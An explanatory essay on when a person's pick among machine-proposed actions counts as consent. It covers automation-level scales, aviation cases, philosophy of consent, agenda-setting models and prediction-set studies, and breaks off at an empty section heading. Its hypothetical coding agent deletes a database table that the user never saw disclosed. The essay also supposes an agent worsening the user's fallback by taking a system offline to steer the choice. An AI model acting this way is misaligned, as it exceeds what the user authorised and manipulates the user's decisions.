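# Implicit human consent when people choose among machine-proposed actions

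## How a machine's proposal becomes an executed action

Implicit consent is authorisation that people infer from someone's conduct when that person has not stated approval. A patient who rolls up a sleeve for an injection is the usual example. People draw the same inference about those who use automated systems that propose actions and wait for a human response. A flight computer waits for the pilot to enable a descent, a decision tool recommends a course to an air traffic controller, and a software agent offers its user a choice of repairs. When the person chooses or accepts a proposal, or fails to object, the machine acts, and people then treat the action as one the person agreed to.

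A person who picks an action may or may not judge it acceptable, so it helps to have separate words for picking and judging. *Selection* is the observable act of picking or accepting an option, whatever the person thinks of it. *Approval* means authorising an action as acceptable in itself, not merely as better than the other options shown. The *option set* is the set of actions the machine presents, which may contain only one. The *outside option* is the possibility of rejecting everything in that set, by doing nothing or by proposing something else.

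Pilots have had to use the outside option in an emergency, rejecting the actions a machine proposed. In November 2010, an engine of Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380, failed soon after take-off from Singapore, and the debris damaged many of the aircraft's systems. Mosier, Fischer and colleagues (2017) describe in *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I* how the crew spent more than 90 minutes responding to alerts from the electronic monitoring system. It listed actions for each fault, often repeating the same ones, while a fuel leak put the aircraft further out of balance. The crew eventually set the listed actions aside, worked out what still functioned, and landed safely using their own plan. They could do so because they knew the aircraft and were carrying out the actions themselves, whereas someone who relies on software to carry out the actions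 is less well placed to refuse what it proposes.

### One decision in four stages

Suppose searches of a company's reservations database have begun to miss some bookings. An employee asks a coding agent, a program built on a language model that can change files and run commands, to fix the problem. The agent offers three repairs: (A) restore last night's backup, (B) rebuild the index the database uses to find records, or (C) move the data to a new table. The employee picks C.

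To help designers decide which functions of a system to automate, and how far, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four functions: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. The coding agent gathers information when it reads the error logs and the structure of the database. It analyses that information when it traces the missing bookings to a fault in the index or the underlying table. The agent and the user share the selection of an action, since the agent narrows the possible repairs to three before the user picks one. The agent alone carries out the action, turning "move the data to a new table" into commands and running them.

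So the user acts at only one of the four stages, and only at the end of it. In other arrangements, the person acts elsewhere in the process. The Qantas crew, for example, performed actions that a machine had already worked out and listed, which is nearly the reverse of the database case. The National Academies' *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) defines automation broadly enough to include both, as any device or system that partly or fully takes over a function a human operator used to perform. Reporting only that a human was in the loop therefore leaves out the stage at which the person acted.

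A person who enters late depends on the machine for whatever came earlier. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) describes what each party needs from the other in such an exchange. To select an action, the person needs a list of options, the factors that bear on the choice and a ranking. To approve an action, the person needs to know what it is, the reasoning behind it and how confident the computer is. Before it starts, the computer needs the approval and any constraints on the activity.

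The user of the coding agent sees little more than three short descriptions. Johnson and colleagues object that the four-stage model sorts functions by type but leaves out how they depend on each other. The objection seems fair, because the user's choice can hardly be better than a diagnosis the user never saw. People are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it.

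### The Sheridan and Verplank scale

The best-known scale of how much of a decision a machine takes on comes from undersea robotics. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms. Fully autonomous robots could not yet do this work, so Sheridan and Verplank described intermediate arrangements. At level 1 of their scale the person does everything, and at level 10 the computer acts and ignores the person. At levels 2 to 6, the machine proposes and the person responds. The table paraphrases these levels from the ten-line version that most later writers reproduce, and its last column shows what each level implies will happen if the person does nothing.

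| Level | What the machine does | What the person can do | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | Choose among all of them | No action |
| 3 | Narrows the alternatives to a few | Choose among those few | No action |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative | Follow the suggestion or not | No action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approve or decline | No action |
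| 6 | Allows a restricted time for a veto, then acts | Veto in time | The action runs |

If a person doesn't respond, perhaps because they are distracted or absent, the machine does not act at levels up to 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

Johnson and colleagues point out that the ten lines condense a three-page table, whose title restricted it to "a single elemental decisive step". The table had separate columns for human and computer, with arrows between them, and it broke the interaction into functions: requesting options, getting options, selecting an action, approving it, starting it, and telling the person about it. The 1978 table therefore separated selecting from approving, and either party could do the selecting. The short list omits most of this detail and mainly describes what the computer does. Sheridan later expressed surprise at how seriously people had taken the published levels.

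The shortening distorted Level 6 the most. In the original wording, the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it", whereas in the ten-line version the person gets "a restricted time to veto". The fuller version also has a gap, at least in the slightly altered excerpt that Johnson and colleagues print. Its human column includes a step for approving the action but none for stopping it, although the description beside it mentions only stopping. They consider this an oversight, but it is also an early example of treating a chance to object as approval.

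Sheridan himself restated the scale in nine levels in *Automation as alien* (2014). At the second level, the computer offers "many" alternatives, no longer a complete set. At the third, it ranks the alternatives by priority, whereas in the ten-line version it narrows them to a few. This matters to the person choosing because a ranking can keep in view the low-placed options that a shortlist removes. Johnson and colleagues raise a related doubt about treating the levels as an ordered scale. If the machine filters the options and the person cannot otherwise learn what they were, it is far from obvious that the person holds more power at a low level than at a higher one.

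The coding agent does not fit any single row. It narrows the alternatives, as at level 3, and then carries out the one the user picks. This resembles level 5, except that the user has chosen among several proposals and has not been asked to approve any of them. Moving data to a new table also takes several elemental steps, and the original scale dealt with one at a time.

### Management by consent and management by exception

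Aviation calls the two sides of the divide between levels 5 and 6 *management by consent*, in which the machine acts only after a person agrees, and *management by exception*, in which it acts unless a person objects. The Airbus A320 was an early case of management by consent, since its flight computer will not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot takes an enabling action. Flight management systems of that generation otherwise worked largely by exception. They could fly a whole route as programmed unless the pilots entered a change, as they often had to when air traffic control altered the cleared path.

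Requiring consent keeps pilots aware of what the aircraft is about to do and gives them a moment to intervene. It also takes up their attention, and they may answer frequent requests without much thought. Management by exception saves this work but can leave pilots less aware of the flight. Its safeguard depends on the *veto window*, the limited time in which a person can stop a proposed action before it runs. Sheridan doubts that this will always be enough time. For example, an air traffic controller alerted to a possible collision by the automation has to drop an unrelated task, look at the situation, understand it, decide, and get a message to the aircraft.

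A designer can use different arrangements for different tasks. The MD-11, a 1990 airliner, reconfigures most of its subsystems after a failure and then informs the crew. But its maker, Douglas, did not fully automate any task that irreversibly affects the aircraft's ability to complete its mission.

Consent can also be defined too broadly. If being able to switch a machine off were enough, people would be consenting to nearly everything that machines do around them. By that standard, pilots of older airliners consented on every flight to the yaw damper, a device that steadies the aircraft against swinging from side to side, because they could switch it off, even though most of them probably gave it no thought.

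### Five kinds of conduct that pass for consent

People infer consent from at least five kinds of conduct. Each has an explicit part, which an observer could find in a log, and an implicit part, which someone has to infer.

The user of the coding agent explicitly chose C over A and B at that moment. The user's acceptance of C in itself is implicit, as is the assumption that the user would rather have C than no repair at all.

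If the agent had proposed only C and asked whether to proceed, a "yes" would have been explicit agreement to C as described, and the only visible alternative would have been to decline. The user's understanding of the description, and their agreement to any steps it left out, would still have been implicit. The user would also have learned less about what else the agent could have done.

When an agent proposes actions in a batch, a person can approve them all at once. For example, the agent might list forty changes to a database above a single button. Pressing the button is explicit agreement to the list, but agreement to any one change must be inferred from that. The inference becomes weaker as the list grows longer than anyone would read.

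Letting a veto window pass provides the least evidence of consent. Suppose the agent announces that it will start C in ten minutes, and the user doesn't respond. The user may have agreed earlier to work under this rule, but has said nothing explicit about C. The log would be the same whether the user was content with C or away at lunch, so treating the silence as consent requires assuming that the notice arrived, that the user read it and could have objected, and that the user chose not to.

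A *standing permission* is consent given once that covers a class of future actions. For example, the user may have told the agent last month that it could change the booking database without asking. This can be the most explicit of the five in form, since the person may have put it in words, but those words describe a class of actions and don't mention C. Someone must still judge whether C belongs to that class and whether the permission still applies. The Sheridan and Verplank scale includes neither standing permissions nor batches, again because it covers only one step.

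### What the user's pick set in motion

All five kinds of conduct raise a question about the *scope of consent*, meaning the steps, effects and later actions that a given consent covers. The question hardly arises when people have composed the steps themselves, because they know what those steps will do. In the late 1970s, an experimental manipulator arm at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology let an operator store a routine of nearly twenty commands for taking a nut off a bolt and dropping it in a box, then run it with one button.

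Responsibility is harder to assign when others have designed what follows from a selection. Sheridan cites the crash of Asiana Flight 214 at San Francisco in 2013. The pilot wanted to descend faster and selected an autopilot mode, but the aircraft was below the altitude set in the system, so the autopilot began to climb. The pilot disconnected it and pulled the thrust levers to idle. That switched the automatic throttle into a mode in which it no longer controlled airspeed, and none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed. The aircraft lost height and then speed, and struck the seawall. The pilot had clearly selected the autopilot mode but had not wanted the climb it caused. Sheridan finds responsibility murky in most such cases, and he asks developers for clear guidelines on who holds authority and who answers for the result.

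The user of the booking database did not write the steps and had no training in them. After the user picks C, the agent creates a new table, copies the bookings into it, connects the booking software to it and deletes the old table. The description of C did not mention the deletion. The log is proof that the user selected C, but it is unclear what the user approved.

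## The conditions under which selecting an option amounts to approving it

When the employee with the faulty booking searches picks C from the coding agent's three repairs, the choice shows that the employee prefers C to A and B, but not necessarily to making no repair. An employee who thinks all three repairs are reckless can still pick the least reckless one.

The employee's pick of C does not show whether they preferred C to no repair. There are 24 ways to rank A, B, C and no repair without ties, and the eight that place C above both A and B are all consistent with the pick. In six of these, C also ranks above no repair, while in the other two the employee would rather have left the database alone. These counts are not probabilities, since the eight rankings need not be equally likely.

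If the agent adds a "none of these" button, picking C shows that the employee also prefers it to no repair, but only if the employee knows about the button. O'Neill (2001), in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, observes that patients may go along with treatment they find far from desirable because they wrongly believe there are no other options.

Preferring C to the outside option is still weak evidence of approval if the outside option is terrible. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, quotes David Hume's example of a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep and can leave only by leaping into the ocean. The man would rather stay on board than drown, but that hardly shows he accepts the captain's authority. Joseph Tussman, a political philosopher, held that an unpleasant alternative does not make a deliberate choice involuntary. That seems right when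 the alternative is merely inconvenient, but not when it is drowning, and Simmons admits that he cannot draw a precise line between such cases.

### A state of mind, an act of communication, or both

How much selecting an option can prove also depends on what consent is, and philosophers disagree about that. On the mental-state view, consent is a state of mind, such as waiving one's claim that another person keep off one's property. Telling the other person only reports a change that has already taken place. Alexander, Hurd and Westen defend a view of this kind in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*. On the behavioural view, the person must both form that state of mind and communicate it, or at least try to. *Permissive consent* (2016) mentions another account, on which consent is a performative, an act of communication that changes what others may do, as a promise or a command does.

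Those who think consent must be communicated compare it to promising, which nobody can do without telling someone. Their opponents compare it to abandoning property, which an owner can do without telling anyone. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, objects that each comparison assumes the conclusion it is meant to support.

Renzo argues from the purpose of consent, which is to let people control how others may treat them and to let those others act without the risk of doing wrong. He concludes that full consent requires the right state of mind in the person who consents and sensitivity to that state of mind in whoever acts on it. Without this sensitivity, the consent is defective, and the person who acts still owes something, such as an apology, compensation or an explanation. In Renzo's example, a parent watches on a security camera as an estranged son is about to take money from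 the parent's car, and silently decides to allow it. Renzo thinks the parent has consented, although the son doesn't know.

Accounts of consent disagree about what a click on an approval screen does. If consent is a state of mind, the click is only evidence of it, and may be misleading, since the employee may have pressed C by accident. If consent is purely an act of communication, the click is the consent, and it is hard to explain why the accident should matter. Singh, in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (2022), finds both accounts incomplete. The mental account does not explain how a private decision gives somebody else new powers, and the communicative account does not explain mistakes in communicating. Requiring both the intention and the click seems the safer standard for machines, because an agent can respond only to the click, but what the employee wanted to allow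 depends on the intention.

A person can consent to something without liking it. Simmons distinguishes consent as an act from consent as a favourable attitude, and only the act changes anyone's rights. The employee may dislike C and still authorise it, so approval in the sense of authorisation can be grudging. But ranking C first does not authorise it, because "Which of these is best?" and "Shall I go ahead?" are separate questions. The coding agent takes one click as the answer to both.

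### From silence to selection

Simmons set out his conditions for silence to count as consent in a 1976 article, *Tacit Consent and Political Obligation*, and kept them in the 1979 book. His target was John Locke's claim that people consent to a government merely by living or travelling in its territory. For contrast, he describes a board meeting. The chairman announces that the next meeting will take place on Tuesday at eight, not at the usual Thursday time, and asks for objections. Nobody speaks. Simmons holds that the members have consented, provided that five conditions hold:

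1. The situation clearly calls for consent, and the person knows this.
2. The person has a reasonable period in which to object and knows how to do so.
3. The person knows when that period ends.
4. Objecting is reasonably easy.
5. Objecting does not have extremely harmful consequences for the person.

A chairman who asked objectors to cut off an arm would violate both the fourth and fifth conditions. One who insisted on a backward handspring would violate only the fourth, and one who had objectors dismissed and imprisoned would violate the fifth. A chairman would violate neither if objectors were just nervous about speaking to him or afraid of losing a lift to the station.

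Someone who selects an option has acted, which makes it more likely that they are awake and looking at the screen. The first condition still applies, because a person can click without knowing that the click authorises anything. The employee might press C expecting to see more detail about it. Simmons calls an act a *sign of consent* only if, given its context and the relevant conventions, it expresses an intention to consent. Other acts only *imply* consent. They may suggest that the person would have agreed if asked, make sense only for someone ready to agree, or create the same duty that consent would, but for another reason, such as fairness. A click on "Option C" may only be evidence that the employee would agree to C if asked, whereas a click on "Run C now" is much closer to a sign of consent.

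The conditions about time still apply to selection, but in a different form. A deadline for objecting is critical when a machine acts at the end of a veto window, but unnecessary when a proposal stays idle until the person responds. A person selecting an option needs to know when the choice becomes final. If the agent starts work at the click, the employee should know that before clicking. The fourth condition applies almost unchanged, so declining every option should be about as easy as picking one.

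The fifth condition is harder to apply here. Read literally, it would mean that a patient with a burst appendix cannot consent to surgery, since refusing could be fatal. In the boardroom cases, however, somebody attaches a penalty to objecting, and Hume's passenger is at sea because others put him there. If the condition covers only harm that another party creates, the employee can consent to C even though bookings will keep going missing without a repair, but could not consent if the agent had locked the reservations system until someone picked an option.

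Simmons applies the condition more widely, including to losses that nobody arranged. He doubts that staying in a country could count as consent to its government, even if the state offered a formal choice and helped people to leave, because emigrants lose home, family and friends. The narrower reading suits machine proposals better, since most people turn to such systems with a problem that will get worse if they do nothing.

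Under Simmons's one exception, the conditions need not hold if the person confirms that their silence meant consent. This resembles ratification in agency law, where a person adopts an act that someone has already done in their name.

### Informed consent and Singh's criteria

Simmons's conditions mostly concern procedure and barely cover what the person knows about the proposal. Informed consent, the standard in medicine, adds disclosure, understanding, voluntariness and the authority to consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* entry, it gives a single non-expert a veto even against many expert physicians. The employee facing a coding agent is in a similar position. In *Some limits of informed consent* (2003), O'Neill argues that the better reason to value informed consent is the assurance that nobody has deceived or coerced the patient.

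Disclosure doesn't guarantee understanding. In *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, Loi and Spielkamp (2021) imagine a man who signs a consent form for an experiment on a dating app without understanding it. The experiment gives him the match that the app's algorithm rates lowest. The match succeeds because his idea of a suitable partner was misguided, but he would have rejected it if he had known how it was chosen. He did not have control over what the app did, even though he signed the form and the match succeeded.

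A choice can be involuntary even without a threat. Loi and Spielkamp also describe a recruiter whose managers strongly encourage her to use software that rates applicants. They have trained her poorly and leave her little time to assess candidates herself, so she feels she has little choice but to rely on the ratings. The pressure comes from her managers, not the software. Philosophers disagree about whether pressure from a third party invalidates consent, and *Consent under coercion* (2023) describes several who think consent can sometimes survive it.

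Even a free and well-informed person can authorise only what they have a right to permit. Simmons defines consent as giving another party a right to act where only the consenter is normally free to act. The employee may have no right to let anyone delete company records. In Singh's example, an agent posts a group photograph for its user, Alice, whose consent does not cover the friends who appear in it.

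Singh combines many of these requirements into nine criteria for consent in systems where software acts on people's behalf. He groups them using a scheme from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, in which people can challenge a communication on objective grounds (whether it is true), subjective grounds (whether the speaker means it) or practical grounds (whether it is justified in its social setting). The table applies the criteria to the employee's pick.

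| Ground | Criterion | Question about the pick of C |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Visibility | Did the employee make an observable choice? |
| Objective | Free will | Did the employee act without coercion? |
| Objective | Truth | Were the employee's beliefs about C true and complete? |
| Subjective | Capacity | Was the employee mentally fit to decide? |
| Subjective | Cognition | Did the employee believe and intend that the pick would authorise C? |
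| Subjective | Attention | Was the employee paying attention? |
| Practical | Statutes | Did the employee meet formal requirements, such as a minimum age? |
| Practical | Power | Was the employee free from domination by the party seeking consent? |
| Practical | Honesty | Did that party avoid misleading the employee? |

A log establishes visibility and little else. In a plain-language summary of the paper, Singh concedes that software cannot establish some of the criteria from a sensor or by asking the user directly, and would need an extensive dialogue. The criteria are a conceptual proposal that Singh has not tested on a working system, and their grouping is loose. For example, the summary classes true beliefs as objective, while the paper's discussion classes them as subjective. The list is still useful because it includes power and honesty, which depend on the party asking for consent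 and which the employee cannot supply by being careful.

### How far consent to an option reaches

Even if the employee's pick meets every condition so far, what C includes is still unsettled. O'Neill argues that consent, like belief, always attaches to a description. A person can accept one description of an event and not another, even when both are accurate, a feature philosophers call *referential opacity*. Consent to a proposal therefore does not automatically extend to what the proposal logically implies, what it causes, or the details of how someone carries it out. A patient may consent to a genetic test without consenting to receive the bad news it brings, if nobody has explained what a positive result would mean.

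*The Scope of Consent* (Dougherty, 2021) argues that the scope of a person's consent depends on evidence about how to interpret their behaviour. An action falls within that scope when (1) the person has consented and has not withdrawn the consent, (2) the evidence available to the other party sufficiently supports the interpretation that the person meant to allow the action, and (3) the evidence that party would have after proper checks also supports it. For example, if a patient agrees to a procedure in faltering English, the doctor should take extra steps to find out what the patient means to allow.

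In *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, a review of Dougherty's book, Ichikawa (2022) agrees that the doctor should check but denies that checking changes what the patient consented to. On Dougherty's principle, a biopsy could begin outside the patient's consent and come within it once the doctor learned more about how the patient speaks, although the patient had done nothing. Ichikawa finds this strange and treats the duty to check as separate from the scope of consent. On this view, a doctor who skips the check is careless but has not assaulted a patient who did agree. On both views, the doctor should ask before acting on unclear words. A coding agent has less excuse than the doctor for not asking, because it wrote the unclear words itself.

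Some steps in C are necessary means. Moving data to a new table requires creating the table and copying the data, so an employee who picked C and then objected to the copying would be hard to understand. O'Neill's caution applies to people who don't know what a description involves. Where any competent reader would expect a step, the evidence Dougherty requires already exists. What readers expect depends on their training, so the same words may cover more when a database administrator picks C than when a hotel receptionist does.

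Whether selecting an option means accepting its side effects depends on whether the person choosing foresaw them. For example, copying the bookings may slow the reservations system for an hour. An employee who knows this and chooses to copy them anyway has accepted the delay, though without wanting it. If only the agent's developers could have foreseen the delay, the employee's choice is not evidence of accepting it, because the employee never weighed it.

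The case for treating approval of an option as covering its undisclosed steps is weakest when the option could be carried out without them. The system may not have decided on some of these steps when the person chooses. *Artificial Intelligence and Consent* (Cameron, 2018) summarises research that treats consent as applying to "a clearly defined action" and finds that the unpredictability of AI systems makes proper notice difficult. The researchers were writing about personal data, and they recommend continual consent over a single agreement. A coding agent raises the same difficulty when it decides on a step only after the employee has picked an option. The option's description could not have disclosed that step, so the agent would have to ask the employee about it.

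### The database repair, with the deletion hidden and then disclosed

In the first version of the example, the employee sees only "move the data to a new table" and picks C, and the agent later deletes the old table. Assume the other conditions were met, with a visible way to decline, no pressure and permission to make repairs. The employee wanted searches to find the missing bookings, and the new table can achieve that whether or not the old one remains. This counts against the argument that deletion is part of moving, as it is when someone moves a file on a computer. Deleting the old table also removes the means of recovery. If the fault that hid some bookings from searches also kept them out of the copy, the deletion destroys the records the employee was trying to find.

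On O'Neill's account, consent to the move does not transfer to the deletion. Dougherty's principle leads to the same result, because the wording supports two readings and a single question would have shown which one the employee meant. On Ichikawa's view, the employee may have taken "move" to include deletion and so consented to it, in which case the fault lies in the failure to check. In Renzo's terms, that consent would be defective at best, because the agent would have deleted the table whatever the employee thought. We cannot tell from the log what the employee thought, so the selection shows authority only for the move.

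In the second version, picking C opens another screen that lists the steps, ending with "delete old table", and nothing runs until the employee presses Continue. An employee who reads the list, understands it and continues has approved the deletion. The case is harder if the employee presses Continue without reading the list. In *Unintentional Consent*, Edward discusses people who sign a contract without reading the small print, which could be called intentional consent because they mean to sign a document that contains it. He also imagines a member of the board in Simmons's example who daydreams through the chairman's announcement and so doesn't object. Edward argues that the daydreamer can count as consenting because he is responsible for not paying attention, whereas Simmons dismisses unintentional consent as absurd.

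If responsibility is the test, the design of the second screen matters. If the screen shows the deletion clearly and gives the employee time to read and a way to go back, the employee is responsible for missing it and has consented to the plan. If the deletion is on the thirtieth line in pale grey type, whoever designed the screen bears more of the responsibility. Singh's criteria include attention, so under them the inattentive employee's consent would be invalid in both cases.

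The deletion might instead appear on a page behind an optional link marked "Details". An employee who never opens the link has done nothing in response to that page, so the case is much closer to the first version. Even an attentive reader may learn too little, since "Delete old table" leaves out whether a backup exists and whether anyone has checked it. An employee who continues, believing the deletion can be undone, has not approved a permanent one.

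### Could an everyday click pass?

One objection to these conditions is that almost no everyday click would meet them, so they would not help anyone tell a good approval screen from a bad one. O'Neill accepts much of the premise, since she holds that people consent in the full sense to "rather little", and that consent can therefore justify rather little. Singh describes the usual practice in computing, notice and choice, in which a company discloses what it will do with people's information and asks them to agree. People agree to whatever terms it offers because the terms are complex and non-negotiable. Giannopoulou (2020), in *Algorithmic systems*, warns that consent to data processing risks becoming a formality, despite European guidance that consent is not free when people have no genuine choice.

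Many clicks need no approval, because choosing a font or sorting a list infringes nobody's rights. For other choices, the conditions can be stricter when the stakes are higher or the action is harder to undo. Manson and O'Neill (2007), in *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics*, argue that consent cannot be fully specific or explicit, and that more specific consent is not always ethically better. Dougherty's principle also allows stricter conditions, because the evidence needed could increase with the harm at stake. For a repair that the employee can reverse with one command, a short description and a visible way to decline may be enough. Before a permanent deletion, the agent should name the deletion, state that it is permanent and ask about it separately.

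Some conditions apply however small the stakes. If an option is described falsely, the person who selects it is agreeing to something other than the real action. An employee with no right to delete company records does not gain one because the records are few. If the person cannot decline all the options, even a trivial choice shows only how they rank them. The amount of detail, the effort spent checking that the person understands, and the need for a separate confirmation can vary with the stakes.

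Scaling also gives power to whoever classifies the stakes, often the company that built the agent, which may prefer fewer interruptions. An action can look reversible when nobody has tried to restore the backup. Making the action easier to undo may then work better than asking for more consent. For example, if the agent kept the old table for thirty days, an employee who had misunderstood option C could still recover the bookings.

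### A checklist for selections

Selecting an option amounts to approving a given step when the answer to each of these questions is yes. If the record isn't enough to answer one of them, the approval is an inference.

1. Could the person reject everything on offer, and did they know it?
2. Did the person know that selecting would authorise the action, and when it would become final?
3. Was refusing about as easy as selecting, and free of any severe penalty?
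4. Before the selection, did the person receive a true description of every step and effect likely to matter to the choice?
5. Did the person pay attention to that description and understand it?
6. Did the person have the right to authorise the step?
7. Does the evidence show that the person meant the selection to cover this step, and would it still do so after a reasonable check?

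## How the choice of options shapes what the person selects

A person may understand an option, prefer it to doing nothing and freely select it, yet still end up far from what they wanted because someone else decided which options to offer. The employee with the faulty booking searches chose among three repairs that the coding agent had already picked from everything it might have done. In the 1970s, two political economists studied votes on public spending to work out how much someone can gain by choosing which options to offer.

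### The agenda-setter model

In many American school districts, officials propose a budget and residents vote for or against it. If residents reject it, spending goes to a fallback level set by law. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, call whoever writes the proposal the *agenda setter*. They assume the setter wants to spend as much as possible, as a superintendent who believes in the value of schools might. Voters can only accept the proposal or get the fallback, even if they would prefer another budget.

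The original model has many voters, but one chooser and some invented numbers are enough to show how it works. Suppose the chooser's ideal level of spending is 50, and the status quo, which continues if the chooser refuses, is 20. The chooser's loss from any level x is its distance from the ideal, |x − 50|. The loss from the status quo is therefore 30, and the chooser accepts any proposal with a loss no greater than that:

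|x − 50| ≤ 30, which means 20 ≤ x ≤ 80.

A setter who wants as much as possible proposes 80. The chooser accepts, although 80 is exactly as far from the chooser's ideal as the status quo is.

Now suppose the setter offers 70, 75 and 80 to the chooser, who wants 50. The losses are 20, 25 and 30, so the chooser freely picks 70 and does prefer it to the status quo. Someone who saw only the log might conclude that the chooser wanted about 70, because 50 was never offered. Adding options does not always help. From 80, 85 and 90, the chooser would pick 80, the same result as when 80 was the only proposal.

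The setter gains more when the status quo is worse. For any status quo q below 50, the setter can get 100 − q, which is 60 if q is 40 and 100 if q is zero. If q is 50 or more, the chooser rejects every increase. In one of Romer and Rosenthal's examples, a highway department asks three voters to pay for a new bridge. If the old bridge is bad enough, a majority approves a new one so expensive that all three would have preferred a cheaper one. Romer and Rosenthal also conclude that most voters may be better off if officials can impose some tax without a vote, because officials can then no longer threaten them with no service at all.

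The employee's fallback, a search that keeps missing bookings, is already poor. Unlike the setter in the model, a software agent might be able to make it worse. If the agent took the reservations system offline before listing its repairs, the employee would accept more drastic proposals.

The model also assumes that the setter knows the chooser's preferences, that there is only one vote, and that an indifferent chooser accepts. The last assumption hardly matters, since the setter could propose 79 instead of 80, but the other two matter more. A setter who wrongly believed that the ideal was 55 would propose 90, and the chooser would refuse. A chooser who expected a second round might also refuse 80, hoping for a better offer, and users of a coding agent can often ask again.

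The model applies wherever an agent's proposals lean consistently in one direction, perhaps because the developer charges by the amount of work or because training favoured large changes. The agent doesn't need to want anything, as a superintendent wants a larger budget. Without such a lean, the person may still miss the best repair, but only by chance.

### What a counter-proposal is worth

If the chooser can make a counter-proposal that the setter must carry out, the chooser proposes 50 and gets it. Having several voters complicates this, because every proposal may lose to another. Romer and Rosenthal concede that a controlled agenda at least produces a decision.

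Even a single chooser needs effort and knowledge to make a counter-proposal. Suppose the effort of working one out is as bad for the chooser as an outcome 10 units further from their ideal. The chooser then accepts anything between 40 and 60, and the setter can get 60. If the effort is as bad as 30 units, the right to make a counter-proposal no longer helps the chooser, and the setter gets 80 again. A database administrator might type a better repair into a box marked "Something else" within a minute, but a hotel receptionist would probably leave it empty because this outside option is hard for them to use.

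The agent could list the repairs it considered and rejected, with a reason for each. This would help the receptionist, because it is easier to recognise a good repair than to invent one, but only if the receptionist can also choose from that list. Someone who learns that 50 was possible but still has to take 80 or nothing is no better off. The list would also omit any repair the agent never generated, and the developer would still decide how many of the rejected ones to show.

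### Prediction sets

The setter in Romer and Rosenthal's model limits the options for the setter's own benefit, but a designer can also limit them to help the person choose well. A *prediction set* is a list of possible answers that an algorithm builds so that the right answer is on it with at least a chosen probability. If X stands for the facts of a case, Y for the right answer and C(X) for the set, the guarantee is:

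P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

Here α is the largest share of cases in which the designer will tolerate a list without the right answer.

Designers can get this guarantee from a method called *conformal prediction*. They start with a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories by giving each possible answer a score between 0 and 1. They run it on a calibration set of cases whose right answers they know. If α is 0.05, they choose a cut-off score that about 95% of the right answers reach. Suppose the cut-off is 0.1 and the classifier gives a blurred photograph 0.6 for dog, 0.25 for cat and less than 0.1 for everything else. The person then sees only dog and cat as options.

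Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, proposed requiring experts to choose from the set C(X). An expert can then be right only when the set contains the right answer, Y, so their chance of being right cannot exceed P(Y ∈ C(X)). With α at 0.05, the set may miss the right answer in up to 5% of cases, and even an expert who never makes a mistake will fail in all of those cases. The 5% is an average, so the failures may be concentrated in one unusual kind of case. Lowering α reduces the failures but enlarges the set, which leaves the expert with more options to sort through. Straitouri and colleagues searched for the balance that would help experts most, and their simulations suggested that such sets could make experts more accurate.

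### Letting people leave the set

Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested whether people do better when they can reject all the options a system proposes. Their 2,751 participants identified what was in noisy photographs, with 16 possible answers. In the strict version, participants had to choose from a subset of those answers proposed by the system. In the lenient version, they could also select "Other" and choose an answer outside the subset. Participants were more accurate in the strict version.

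An "Other" option can fail to improve accuracy, even though it only adds to what people can do, because they don't always know when to use it. Suppose the set misses the right answer in 5% of cases, and people who can choose "Other" get half of those right. They gain 2.5 percentage points. In the remaining 95% of cases, the right answer is in the set, and anyone who chooses "Other" gives it up. If people lose 2.6% of those cases this way, they lose about as much as they gained (0.95 × 0.026 ≈ 0.025). As the algorithm improves, the set misses fewer right answers, so "Other" can add less accuracy.

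The experiment is therefore evidence that an outside option does not help people get more right answers, but it is not evidence that people can consent without one. Choosing "Other" for a photograph is just a different guess about a fact, whereas rejecting every repair means that no repair takes place. A designer could use a strict set and still ask separately whether to carry out the chosen option, but neither arrangement in the experiment did this.

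### Cases the person would have got right alone

Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, measured what people lose under strict use. They define *counterfactual harm* as what happens when a person would have answered correctly alone but would fail with the system. Nobody can observe the same person answering the same case both ways under identical conditions, so the measure needs an assumption. The assumption is that shortening a list never makes someone miss the right answer if it is still on the list. Harm then occurs exactly when the person is right alone and the set leaves out the right answer:

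H = P(the person is right alone and Y ∉ C(X)).

A designer can estimate H before anyone relies on the system, using answers that people gave without it. H cannot be larger than the share of cases in which the set misses the right answer. No experiment can confirm the assumption, however, because it concerns what the same person would have done otherwise. Straitouri and colleagues also use a weaker assumption that experiments can check, which is that a shorter list containing the right answer doesn't lower people's success rate. This assumption gives a range for the harm, often a wide one.

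The researchers applied the measure to 32,431 answers from 145 people who had labelled noisy photographs on their own. Every system that narrowed the choice caused some harm. The most accurate systems caused harm in more than 1% of cases, so a designer who set 1% as the limit would have had to choose a less accurate one. Data from the 2,751 participants in the earlier experiment led to the same conclusion. However, all the photographs came from one collection, and the measure counts every mistake equally, whether it is a missed tumour or a mislabelled cat.

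Doctors already use lists of this kind, and US rules on medical software take account of whether a program lists options. In a study cited by Straitouri and colleagues, Jain and colleagues found that physicians and nurses using a Google tool for skin conditions improved their diagnoses in one of every eight to ten cases. A benefit of that size could easily justify offering the list. Forbidding doctors to choose a diagnosis outside the list would be harder to justify, because the patients who benefit are not the same people as those who lose a correct diagnosis.

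### Narrowing the actions in a wildfire game

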